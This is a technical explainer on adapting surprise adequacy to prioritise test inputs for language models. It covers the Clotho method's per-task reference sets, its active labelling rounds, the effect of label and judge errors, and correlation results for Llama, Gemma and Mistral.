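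Weiss and Tonella provide the best evidence, because they repeated their retraining experiments 100 times and compared every method with random choice. Surprise did best on the corrupted film reviews. Random choice gave an accuracy of 81.45%. DSA raised this by 0.48 percentage points, PC-MDSA by 0.47 and DeepGini by 0.37. They suggest that surprise may have done best here because the data was text or because of the kind of corruption. DSA's lead over DeepGini is about 11 reviews in 10,000, and overall they found no statistically significant difference between DSA and the simple uncertainty scores as guides to retraining.

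## Why the measure does not carry over directly to language models

The networks that classified film reviews had a labelled training set and only two outputs. A large language model learns from a huge body of general text and writes free text. This causes problems for the reference set, the classes, the covariance matrix and the labels that say whether an input passed.

### Training data are a poor reference set

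Language models acquire most of their abilities in pre-training, where they learn to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The original design of surprise adequacy would use that collection as the reference set, but testers can rarely get it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found training data to be one of the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies include Meta, Google and Mistral, which make the three models that Yoon and colleagues tested. Anyone can download these models and record their hidden states for a test input, but comparing those with the hidden states for the training data requires having that data.

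Even if a tester had the training data, recording traces for all of it would take about a third of the computation used to train the model, because training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as running it through the model. The tester could use a random sample instead, but it might contain almost nothing that resembles the task.

A more basic problem is that closeness to the pre-training data is a weak predictor of whether the model can do a task. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) studied several models, including Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they searched the whole Pile for the most similar document. In every task they examined, the questions Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to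 their nearest document than the ones it got wrong.

The paper also gives an example of why this happens. The model can easily tell whether a forum post is about bicycles or theoretical computer science, but it does no better than guessing at whether someone wrote the same post before or after noon. The posts are almost equally similar to the training data for both tasks.

This evidence is indirect because Yauney and colleagues measured similarity with a separate text-comparison model rather than Pythia's own activations. They also suggest that all their questions may have been so close to the training data that the remaining differences did not matter.

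Yoon and colleagues tried using the average log-probability that the tested model assigns to a prompt's tokens. Pre-training raises the probability of text like the training data, so this is a rough measure of how familiar the prompt is. Across eight tasks and three models, the Spearman correlation between this measure and the share of correct answers never exceeded 0.142, and it was negative in 16 of the 24 combinations. When Mistral had to add up the odd numbers in a list, the correlation was −0.434, so it tended to fail more often on more familiar prompts.

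Newer work shows that closeness does matter when the comparison is between training collections. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of three sizes from scratch on four collections and tested them on ten benchmarks. If Q(w) is the share of a benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is that word's share of the training text, they measured the mismatch as

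cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Collections with a lower cross-entropy produced models with higher accuracy on every benchmark. But a tester has to rank the inputs of one task for one finished model, so knowing which collection would have produced a better model does not help.

### Free text has no classes

DSA needs references with the same predicted class as the new input. When the task is to correct the spelling of a sentence, almost every input has its own correct output. If the tester treated each distinct output as a class, most new inputs would have no references in their class, so the tester could not compute DSA for them. Kim and Yoo left DSA out of their question-answering experiments in 2021 because the task has no classes. Without classes, the per-class versions of LSA and MDSA also have no way to group references.

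Some language-model tasks do have classes, such as sorting news articles into four topics. Per-class scores would work there, but the tester could compute them only after the model answers, because the answer determines which class to use.

LSA and MDSA can be computed without classes, as they are for networks that steer cars. But without them, a prompt can get a low surprise score because it resembles reference prompts that require a quite different answer.

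Neuron coverage does not require classes, but it works no better on language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several models and found that altered inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than those that did not.

### Hidden states have more dimensions than there are references

A hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, the model in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). A tester who labels inputs by hand may have only 500 references, and 500 traces vary in at most 499 independent directions. For Llama, that leaves at least 3,597 directions in which the traces don't vary. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the tester can't compute MDSA, or LSA with the usual kernel.

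Suppose a trace has three neurons and the only references are (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which vary only along the first neuron. A new trace at (1, 0.1, 0) is midway between them except for a deviation of 0.1 along the second neuron, where the variance is zero. The measure divides 0.1² by that variance, so the new trace counts as infinitely surprising. Almost every new prompt will deviate slightly in at least one of the 3,597 directions in which Llama's references don't vary. Adding a small value to the diagonal of the matrix avoids the division by zero, but the score then depends largely on the value chosen. With 0.000001, the deviation of 0.1 adds 10,000 to the squared distance, and with 0.01 it adds 1.

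Dropping neurons with low variance isn't a practical way to make the covariance matrix invertible. With 500 references, the tester would have to discard at least 3,597 of the 4,096 neurons, most of which vary normally. Scott's rule, which sets the kernel width, would be useless in any case, because its factor for 500 references and 4,096 dimensions is 0.998, making each kernel practically as wide as the whole reference set. DSA doesn't need a covariance matrix, but it requires inputs to be divided into classes.

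Yoon and colleagues avoid the problem by applying PCA first. However, PCA keeps the directions in which the references vary most, and these may not be the ones that separate passing inputs from failing ones.

### The same input can pass and fail

An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes a picture, whereas a language model's answer to the same prompt usually varies. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program should always pick the most likely token and so produce the same text each time.

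Outputs still vary somewhat between runs at a temperature of zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 9% of repeated runs for Llama 3.1 8B and 24% for GPT-4o mini. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Two differently worded answers may both be correct, so these figures overstate how often the verdict on correctness changes.

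The surprise score itself is not affected if the trace comes from the last token of the prompt, because the model computes that hidden state before the first random draw. The labels are affected, and the tester needs them both to pick references that the model handles correctly and to check whether the ranking works. The ten-run rule of Yoon and colleagues, which requires more than five correct answers, reduces the noise. If the runs are independent, the chance that an input passes is as follows:

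| True share of correct answers | Chance of passing on one run | Chance of passing under the ten-run rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% |

The rule works well for inputs that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For inputs that it gets right about half the time, the rule is hardly better than a single run and takes ten times as much compute.

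### Surprise in earlier text models

Kim and Yoo ran into some of these problems before large language models became common. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering* (2020), they tested surprise on BiDAF, a network that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a given paragraph. They used 87,599 training questions as references and ranked 10,570 test questions.

BiDAF computes a vector for every word in the paragraph, and paragraphs differ in length, so Kim and Yoo averaged the vectors to give every trace the same number of entries. Averaging loses information about individual words. Each vector has four sections that combine the paragraph and the question in different ways, so they computed LSA for the whole vector and for each section. The table gives the percentage of questions that BiDAF answered exactly right. The random figures are averages over 20 samples.

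| Score | 100 most surprising questions | 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MDSA | 27.0% | 44.6% |
| LSA, whole vector | 31.0% | 45.4% |
| LSA, section 1 | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| LSA, section 2 | 30.0% | 46.0% |
| LSA, section 3 | 38.0% | 42.2% |
| LSA, section 4 | 30.0% | 45.0% |

With MDSA, a tester who labelled the first hundred questions would find 73 wrong answers instead of about 55. Kim and Yoo conclude that all the scores can prioritise inputs effectively, but section 1 did no better than random choice.

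Over the whole test set, LSA on the whole vector separated correct from incorrect answers only weakly. It averaged −158.4 for correct answers and −152.8 for incorrect ones, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If both groups followed normal distributions, that would give a ROC-AUC of roughly 0.57. The difference is highly statistically significant, but with more than 10,000 questions even a small difference would be. Significance was also a poor guide to how hard the top-ranked questions were. The Section 4 score was the only one for which Kim and Yoo found no significant difference between correct and incorrect answers, yet the first hundred questions it ranked were among the hardest.

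The reference set was probably part of the problem. It consisted of BiDAF's training questions, and BiDAF answered only 51.86% of those correctly. When Kim and Yoo plotted the traces, the training questions covered almost the same area as the test questions, both those BiDAF answered correctly and those it got wrong. A new question could be close to the training data because it resembled a training question that BiDAF had got wrong.

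In 2021, Kim and Yoo extended the work to nine networks and three kinds of task. For text classification, they gave each network a whole text and recorded one trace. Accuracy fell steadily as surprise rose, and ordinary LSA, DSA and MDSA were good enough. The exception was a set of film-review phrases with five grades of sentiment, of which the network classified only 44.6% correctly. Kim and Yoo suggest that training data can't serve as a reference when a network has learned it so badly.

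The results were worse for networks that label names in a sentence, where each name was a separate input with its own trace. For some labels, LSA or MDSA barely distinguished easy names from hard ones, and for others LSA ranked them in reverse order. The multimodal versions, which allow for several groups of references, corrected some of these failures.

Question answering remained the hardest task. This time Kim and Yoo joined the activations for the first and last words of the answer, so the network had to answer before they could compute a score. The DocQA network answered questions with high LSA correctly more often than questions with low LSA. MDSA made no difference on BiDAF, although it had given the best result a year earlier. The traces now came from different words, and this version of BiDAF was more accurate. Either change could explain the weaker result, so a good result with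 one trained network and one kind of trace may not hold when a tester changes either.

### Why each task needs its own references

Using only inputs that the model handles correctly solves the problem of references that the network got wrong. It leaves open whether inputs from different tasks can share one reference set. Yoon and colleagues examined this in Llama 3.1 8B before designing *Clotho*. Their eight tasks were:

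- adding up the odd numbers in a list
- fixing typos from GitHub, a site where programmers share code
- repairing invalid JSON
- extracting the names of machine-learning models from paper abstracts
- labelling parts of speech
- correcting misspelt words
- finding syntax errors in Python code
- sorting news articles by topic

They recorded the last prompt token's hidden state for each input and reduced it to ten dimensions with PCA. The tasks formed almost completely separate clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.9579 (the maximum is 1). The average cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors, was 0.0265 within a task and 1.1272 between tasks.

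Some of this separation is to be expected because all the prompts in a task share the same instruction, so the clusters may reflect the wording of the templates as much as the demands of the tasks. The two closest clusters, at a distance of 0.2617, were for typos and misspelt words. This suggests that the kind of task matters too, though the templates for these two tasks may also use similar words.

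Whatever the cause, the differences between tasks are about 43 times as large as those within a task. If a tester put all eight tasks into one reference set and fitted a single covariance matrix, the differences between tasks would dominate the matrix. Two spelling prompts would get nearly the same score, even if the model could handle only one of them. A prompt from a ninth task might be far from every reference and score as very surprising, however easy it was.

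Yoon and colleagues then tested whether passing and failing inputs separate better in a space built for their own task. They fitted PCA to the passing inputs of the spelling task and projected all the spelling inputs into that space, including the failing ones. For comparison, they projected the same inputs into a space fitted to passing inputs from the news task. They measured the separation with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which in one dimension is

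(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the passing and failing groups, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. The ratio is 0 when the means are equal and grows as the groups move apart. For two normal distributions, the ROC-AUC is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than the square root of the ratio. The table uses this formula to convert the ratios to ROC-AUC, but the results are only a rough guide because the hidden states have more than one dimension.

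| Task | Ratio in its own space | Approximate ROC-AUC | Ratio in another task's space | Approximate ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misspelt words | 0.736 | 0.80 | 0.314 | 0.71 |
| Adding odd numbers | 0.593 | 0.78 | 0.246 | 0.69 |
| Repairing JSON | 0.101 | 0.62 | 0.015 | 0.55 |

Each task separates better in a space built from its own reference inputs, probably because PCA keeps the directions in which those inputs vary. News articles differ in subject and style, while spelling prompts differ in which words are misspelled and how badly, so a space built from news articles can discard much of the variation among spelling prompts. This is a good reason to build one reference set per task, although a team with eight prompt templates then has to label eight sets.

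The ratios cover only three of the eight tasks, and the projections used passing inputs from large datasets that already had labels. These results show that the hidden states contain a signal, but a tester with a few hundred labels may not recover all of it.

The signal for JSON repair is weak even in the task's own space. Its ratio of 0.101 means the averages for passing and failing inputs differ by less than half a standard deviation, so most of the two groups overlap. The spelling task has a ratio three times as high in the wrong space.

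The Fisher ratio may understate how well a mixture can separate passing from failing JSON inputs, because it compares only one average for each group. If passing inputs formed two equal clusters at −5 and 5 and failing inputs sat at 0, both averages and the ratio would be 0, yet a mixture with two components would separate the groups easily. The JSON inputs form several clusters, but the mixture in *Clotho* reached a correlation of only 0.38 on them, so using references from the right task does not guarantee a strong ranking.

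## Building and labelling a reference set for one language-model task

A team that needs a separate reference set for every prompt template will want to label as few inputs as possible for each. *Clotho* builds the set in small batches, using the labels collected so far to choose the next inputs. The tester starts with a large pool of unlabelled inputs for the task, such as 10,000 sentences with spelling mistakes. The tester then runs the model once on each prompt, without generating an answer, and records the hidden state of the last token.

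### Ten seeds and a pass label

The tester also writes ten inputs by hand, with their correct answers. These seeds represent the few working examples that a developer usually has before serious testing begins. Yoon and colleagues took none of their seeds from their datasets. The model should handle the seeds reliably, because the first mixture describes only them.

An input passes if the model answers it correctly in at least six of ten runs, and fails otherwise. Six correct answers count as much as ten, so the passing references can include inputs that the model gets wrong in four of ten runs. Yoon and colleagues accept that other definitions are possible, and a team testing a payment system might reasonably require nine correct answers. A stricter rule keeps only inputs that the model answers more reliably, but leaves fewer references from which to estimate what the model does well.

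### One round of labelling

Each round has five steps:

1. Choose the number of PCA dimensions and the number of mixture components.
2. Fit the Gaussian mixture to the passing references only.
3. Select the five inputs in the pool for which the mixture is least sure which component they belong to.
4. Select five more, one at a time, each as far as possible from every input already labelled or selected.
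5. Run the ten new inputs ten times each, label them and add them to the reference set.

Starting from ten seeds, 49 rounds bring the set to 500. The finished mixture then gives every remaining input its LSA.

Step 3 uses each component's share of the density at an input. If component j has weight wⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ, and f(x) is the density of the whole mixture, that share is

rⱼ(x) = wⱼ N(h(x) | μⱼ, Cⱼ) / f(x)

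where h(x) is the hidden state after PCA. The uncertainty is the entropy of these shares, −Σ rⱼ log rⱼ. In the earlier one-neuron example, with components centred on −5 and 5, an input at 0 has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. An input at 5 belongs almost entirely to one component, so its entropy is practically zero. The rule therefore selects the input in the gap.

Yoon and colleagues call this exploitation, because it refines the description of regions that the mixture already covers. But both components describe passing inputs, so the entropy measures uncertainty about which group of passing inputs a new input belongs to, not about whether it will pass. If two components overlap in the middle of one large cluster, the inputs with the highest entropy may be ordinary ones that the model handles easily.

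Step 4 explores the pool by picking the input farthest from its nearest labelled input. This rule comes from adaptive random testing, a method for spreading out test inputs for ordinary software. Suppose the labelled inputs lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the pool contains inputs at 4, 13 and 20. Their distances to the nearest labelled input are 4, 3 and 10, so the rule picks the one at 20 and then the one at 4. Failing references count as labelled here, so exploration doesn't keep returning to places where the model has already failed.

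### Choosing the dimensions and components

PCA reduces each hidden state to a few coordinates, one for each of the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The best number of directions differs between tasks, so *Clotho* starts with ten and, in every round, checks the current number against ten more and ten fewer. The minimum is five, so the first candidates are 5, 10 and 20.

The comparison uses three-fold cross-validation. The program divides the references into three parts, fits a mixture to the passing inputs in two of them, and computes the density at every input in the third. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between an input's density and its share of correct answers over the ten runs. It repeats this for each third and keeps the number of dimensions with the highest average correlation.

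Failing inputs affect the final scores through this check, although they never enter the density. The first round has hardly any failures, so the check has very little data to use. With 100 references, each third contains about 33 inputs, and the average of three such correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.10. Differences between the candidates are somewhat more reliable than that because all of them are tested on the same inputs, but the early choices of dimension must still be close to guesswork.

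*Clotho* adjusts the number of components according to perplexity, which measures how many of them the mixture is really using. For weights w₁ to w_K, it is

perplexity = exp(−Σ wⱼ log wⱼ)

Two components with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have a perplexity of exp(0.693), or 2, so both are fully used. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 and the perplexity is 1.38, because one component has most of the weight. *Clotho* starts with five components. It removes one if a few dominate and adds one if many are active, up to a maximum of 50. *Clotho* gives no numerical cut-off for "a few" or "many", so anyone who reimplements the method has to take the cut-offs from its code.

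Perplexity can be high even when the clusters aren't real. If five components split one round cluster into equal parts, the perplexity is 5 and the rule may add a sixth component. Ten seeds are also too few for five components, because two points each aren't enough to show the shape of a cluster in ten dimensions. The first few batches will therefore probably depend more on exploration and luck than on the mixture's uncertainty.

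### What 500 references cost

Running 500 reference inputs ten times each produces 5,000 outputs, and each one has to be judged. Yoon and colleagues chose tasks with unambiguous correct answers, so a program could judge the outputs. A team with a similar task has to supply at most 500 correct answers, one per input. For a task such as summarising customer complaints, someone has to read and judge every output, which would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds per summary.

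The tester can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as an input has six correct answers or five wrong ones, since the remaining runs can't change the label. An input that the model gets right 90% of the time then needs about 6.7 runs on average, and one that it gets right half the time needs about 8.3. But stopping early makes the estimated share of correct answers less precise, and the choice of dimensions depends on that estimate.

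Scoring the rest of the pool requires only the hidden state of each prompt, with no generations. Running all 10,000 inputs of the spelling task ten times would take 100,000 generations, twenty times as many as the reference set needs. Fitting the mixture to 500 references took only 4.4 seconds on average and at most 14 seconds, including choosing the dimensions and components.

Five hundred references made up only 5.4% of the inputs on average across the eight tasks, partly because Yoon and colleagues deliberately chose large datasets, with between 6,000 and 20,518 inputs. A team with 1,000 recorded inputs would have to label half of them, and would find many of its failures in the process.

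Fewer labels may be enough. Averaged over all eight tasks and three models, the correlation between *Clotho*'s scores and the share of correct answers was 0.33 with 100 references, 0.35 with 300 and 0.37 with 500. More labels helped most for Mistral on the task of finding syntax errors, where the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.39. On the spelling-correction task, the correlation fell slightly for all three models. A tester could reasonably stop at 100 labels, check the ranking on a small random sample and label more only if the ranking is poor.

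If the team changes the model or rewrites the template, it has to record the hidden states again, as it would for a retrained classifier, and repeat the 5,000 runs, because the pass labels may change too. The correct answers remain valid as long as the task is the same, so the team doesn't have to repeat the human part of the work.

### Which inputs are worth labelling

Yoon and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the 500 references: their balanced rule, exploration alone, exploitation alone and random selection. The balanced rule's average correlation was, in relative terms, 16.06% higher than that of random selection and 2.54% higher than that of exploration, the second-best method. Since the balanced rule averaged about 0.37, random selection must have averaged about 0.32, and exploration less than 0.01 below the balanced rule.

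The balanced rule had only a small overall lead over exploration, but the differences on individual models were larger. It beat exploration by 10.05% on Gemma and 8.05% on Llama, while exploration was ahead by about 10% on Mistral. The best rule also varied from task to task. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the clusters, and illustrate it with the first 100 references that each rule chose for two tasks on Llama.

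The misspelt words form the single cluster described earlier, with passing and failing inputs towards opposite sides. Exploration selects inputs far from those already labelled, so it picks many near the edges, where the model tends to fail. Each failing input uses up a label without adding to the density of passing inputs. Exploitation stays close to the passing seeds and so covers the passing side of the cluster better. Random selection also does well here, because most inputs pass and a random sample spreads over the whole cluster.

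For adding odd numbers, the hidden states form many separate clusters, and the seeds may all lie in just a few of them. Exploitation chooses between components already in the mixture, so it can miss a distant cluster of passing inputs. Every input in that cluster would then look very surprising, even if the model handles it easily. Exploration reaches the outer clusters quickly because they are far from everything labelled so far. Random selection finds the large clusters but may take only one or two inputs from the small ones.

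Mistral fails more often than the other models, and exploitation generally worked badly on it. Yoon and colleagues suspect that its passing inputs form smaller and more scattered clusters. Their September 2025 preprint concluded that such clusters are harder to model. The 2026 version adds that, with so little data at the start, the mixture's uncertainty becomes unreliable and keeps the selection in a few local regions. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the second is consistent with how little evidence ten seeds provide.

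Outliers cause the same trouble in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to label for training a model. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of selection methods on questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. The methods failed to beat random choice. They tended to choose groups of unusual questions that the models could not learn, such as those about text inside a picture, and became more efficient as the researchers removed such questions from the pool.

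Which inputs to label also depends on how many labels the team can collect. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues for labelling typical examples when labels are few and unusual ones when they are plentiful, because a model trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. For summarising text, *DUAL* (2025) combines diversity with uncertainty and achieves good coverage while avoiding most outliers, much as the balanced rule is meant to do. These studies trained models, whereas *Clotho* only fits a density, so their findings may not apply to it. They still suggest a version that starts in the crowded parts of the pool and explores later. Yoon and colleagues did not try this; they fixed the split at half and half and mention adaptive tuning as future work.

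Recording hidden states requires no labels, so a tester can check how the pool clusters before labelling any of it. Several well-separated clusters are a reason to explore more, and a single large one is a reason to explore less. The tester can't tell from the clustering alone which clusters pass.

Random selection also lets a team estimate how often the model fails, an advantage these correlations don't measure. If 70% of 490 randomly chosen inputs pass, the standard error of that figure is about two percentage points. References chosen by the balanced rule can't give such an estimate directly, because they over-represent gaps and outliers. Other designs measure accuracy better than either. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reduced the squared error of the estimate by up to 28% compared with random selection, with 70 labels. A team that needs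 both a ranking and a failure rate may accept the loss of 0.05 in correlation and use a random reference set.

### When few inputs pass

The mixture learns only from passing inputs, so the same number of labels provides far fewer training examples on a hard task. The table shows the share of inputs that pass.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misspelt words | 88% | 80% | 77% |
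| Sorting news articles | 81% | 77% | 75% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Repairing JSON | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| Extracting model names | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| Fixing GitHub typos | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| Adding odd numbers | 59% | 57% | 8% |
| Finding syntax errors | 40% | 34% | 28% |

If the tester chose 490 inputs at random, Gemma would pass about 431 when correcting misspelt words, but Mistral would pass only about 39 when adding odd numbers. Including the seeds, Mistral would have roughly 49 passing references, or about ten for each of five components. A component in ten dimensions needs at least eleven points before its covariance matrix can be inverted, so the program can fit the mixture only by adding a small value to the matrix's diagonal.

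The inputs for the syntax-error search come from *Bug In the Code Stack*, a benchmark by Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024) in which a model must find a simple syntax error in a large amount of Python code. They found that models have more trouble locating something in code than in ordinary text. Yoon and colleagues could not write ten inputs that the models reliably passed, however simple they made them, so they had to start with fewer.

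A ranking can be useful even when the pass rate is low. *Clotho* reached a correlation of 0.43 on Mistral's odd-number task, perhaps because the few lists that Mistral can add have a lot in common. A tester who can't write enough seeds can also draw some from the pool. At Llama's pass rate of 34% on syntax errors, about ten of 30 random inputs would pass, and testing all 30 would take 300 runs.

### Answers that are partly right

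All eight tasks have answers that are right or wrong. Replies from a counselling chatbot or a language tutor need a finer judgement, and a reply may be accurate but rude. Yoon and colleagues propose scoring each reply, for example from 0 to 1, and counting an input as passing if its reply scores above a threshold. They also suggest two ways to judge replies on several criteria, but tested neither.

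A team could combine the criteria and admit only inputs whose replies are good enough overall. This keeps a single reference set, but requiring replies to meet every criterion can make that set small. If 80% of inputs meet each of three independent criteria, only 51% meet all three. Averaging the scores avoids this but can admit an input whose reply is false but very polite.

The alternative is a separate reference set for each criterion, such as one for accuracy and one for tone. All of them can use the same 500 inputs and 5,000 replies, but three criteria would require 15,000 verdicts. With separate rankings, the tester would also know what kind of failure to expect. The ranking for tone would work only if the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains some sign of how polite the reply will be, which nobody has shown for *Clotho*.

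An agent that uses tools is harder to label, because it can call a tool with invalid arguments, misread the result or reason badly afterwards. Yoon and colleagues suggest scoring the hidden state before each action. Each kind of step would then need its own definition of a pass.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A label can be wrong because the answer key is wrong or because the question has no single answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, had several leading models answer questions from fifteen well-known benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In the fourteen text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and corrected the answers to another 26. There may be more faulty questions, because they did not inspect those on which every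 model agreed with the key.

Badly posed questions were twelve times as common as wrong answers, so checking only the answers would miss most of the problems. The worst group was reading comprehension, where 193 of 750 questions were removed, often because it was impossible to list every acceptable answer. A team extracting facts from documents can expect similar problems.

Mechanical labelling rules are another common cause of wrong labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for benchmark questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of their 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% had a wrong label according to GPT-5.4's summary of verdicts from several strong models. Most of the errors they traced came from rules that marked an answer correct if it met a formal condition. Others were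 carried over from an older dataset.

Some of the data behind *Clotho* has similar weaknesses. The GitHub typos come from *GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019), which collected changes that programmers had described with the word "typo". About a third of the changes that Hagiwara and Mita checked altered the meaning of the text. They trained a classifier to recognise real corrections. Its precision for English was 0.874, so about one in eight of the changes it accepts is not a real correction. No model can guess a new meaning from the original line, so such an input would count as a failure. Llama fails on 52% of the typo inputs, and some of these failures may therefore be due to faults in the data.

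The news task uses 7,600 articles from AG News, a standard collection. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) examined a smaller language model's errors on an AG News test set of the same size. It found a group of 139 articles, nearly all labelled science and technology, that the model mostly classified as business. One begins "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". This group accounts for more than a quarter of the model's 475 errors. The paper suggests that the articles' labels are wrong.

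A group of errors like this harms *Clotho* more than the same number of scattered errors, which remove only a few passing references from regions that have plenty of others. If every article about a technology company's profits is labelled a failure, the density is too low in that region, and similar articles go to the top of the ranking even though the model classifies them sensibly. Their high ranking would even count as a success in the usual evaluation, which uses the same labels to decide which inputs fail.

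Labelling errors can matter more often in tagging tasks, because one wrong tag can spoil a whole sentence. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) reports that 186 sentences, or 5.38% of the test set of CoNLL-2003, a collection with labelled names, contain at least one wrong label. One of them labels "China" as a person. The part-of-speech task uses different data, but if its checker required every tag to match, a single wrong reference tag could cause a model to fail a sentence it had tagged correctly.

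Sometimes the categories are unclear. In *FrenchNews-7* (2026), two language models and two people sorted 300 hard-to-place French articles into seven news sections. Agreement among three of the four raters was 0.789 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The raters disagreed most about society, culture and the economy, and the paper concludes that the borders between sections are ambiguous even for people. Opinions and insults are even harder to categorize. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports that 23.3% of labels were wrong in a sentiment dataset, 31.7% in one on political and social stances, and 48.7% in one on hate speech. It attributes the last figure partly to unclear standards and fuzzy category boundaries, so many of these "errors" may be differences of interpretation.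 For such tasks, a written standard would probably improve the reference set more than extra labels.

### Mistakes by people and model judges

Teams often have another language model judge the answers, which makes 5,000 verdicts affordable. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), such judges accept some bad answers and reject some good ones, yet most evaluations either treat the judges' verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections.

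Running each input ten times protects against random mistakes. If a judge accepts 30% of bad answers at random, an input that the model always gets wrong has about a 5% chance of receiving the six acceptances needed to pass. Repetition doesn't help when the judge consistently makes the same error as the model, or when the answer key is wrong, because the same mistake then affects all ten verdicts.

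Borderline inputs are more exposed even to random mistakes. If the model's true share of correct answers is θ, and the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, the share it accepts is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

An example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets q₁ to 0.9 and q₀ to 0.7. At those rates, if 50% of an input's answers are correct, the judge accepts about 60%, and the input's chance of passing under the ten-run rule rises from 38% to 63%. The paper estimates q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have also judged, and uses them to correct the overall pass rate. *Clotho* needs a label for each input, and correcting the average doesn't provide one. A tester could compensate for these error rates by requiring seven acceptances instead of six, but that assumes the judge is equally reliable on every kind of input.

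The human verdicts used to measure the judge can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if testers treat those verdicts as the truth, their estimates of q₁ and q₀ measure how closely the judge agrees with the human verdicts, including the wrong ones.

False passes are particularly harmful on hard tasks. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 500 are wrong, equally often for passing and failing inputs. If 70% of the inputs should pass, about 340 end up in the density and only 7 or 8 of them don't belong there. If only 8% should pass, about 61 end up in the density and 23 of them, more than a third, are failures that the mixture treats as familiar. The tester can remove the false passes by rechecking only those 61 labels.

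## How well surprise finds failures of language models

Yoon and colleagues evaluated *Clotho* on their eight tasks with three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They used 500 labelled references per task, scored the remaining inputs, and repeated this ten times with different random numbers. The *Clotho* results below are averages over the ten runs.

*Clotho* compares its score with three others that also need no output from the model: MDSA, a fixed mixture, and the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens. The fixed mixture is a simplified version of Clotho's method that always uses five components and ten dimensions. MDSA and the fixed mixture use randomly chosen references, and the log-probability needs no labels.

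### How closely the scores follow the share of correct answers

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the share of correct answers over ten runs, averaged over the eight tasks. A positive value means the model tends to do better on inputs that are more familiar according to the score.

| Score | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clotho* | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
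| Fixed mixture | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| MDSA | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Log-probability of the prompt | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

*Clotho* had the highest correlation in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and model, tying with the fixed mixture in one of them. The fixed mixture was best in seven of the others and MDSA in three.

Without one task, adding odd numbers, *Clotho*'s average lead over the fixed mixture shrinks from 0.07 to 0.04. On that task, the correlations on Llama were 0.55 for *Clotho* and 0.17 for the fixed mixture, probably because the mixture's five components and random sample describe the task's many clusters badly. The fixed mixture did better on sorting news articles with all three models. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a few components and random references are enough when the inputs form one continuous region. A team that wants a simple method could therefore start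 with the fixed mixture, unless a plot of the hidden states shows many clusters.

### Why the probability of the prompt is a poor guide

The log-probability of a prompt measures how predictable its text is, which has little to do with how hard the task is. A sentence about an obscure village may be improbable even though it contains an obvious spelling mistake. Averaging over the prompt also hides the effect of a single token. If a misspelling lowers the log-probability of one token from −4 to −10 in a prompt of 60 tokens, the average falls by only 0.1, and an unusual subject could easily change it by more.

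Mistral, Gemma and Llama all failed more often on the more probable prompts when adding odd numbers. They showed the same pattern when extracting the names of machine-learning models from abstracts, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.43. List length could explain the result for odd numbers. The later tokens in a long list are easier to predict because the pattern of numbers and commas has repeated many times, but a long list is also harder to add up.

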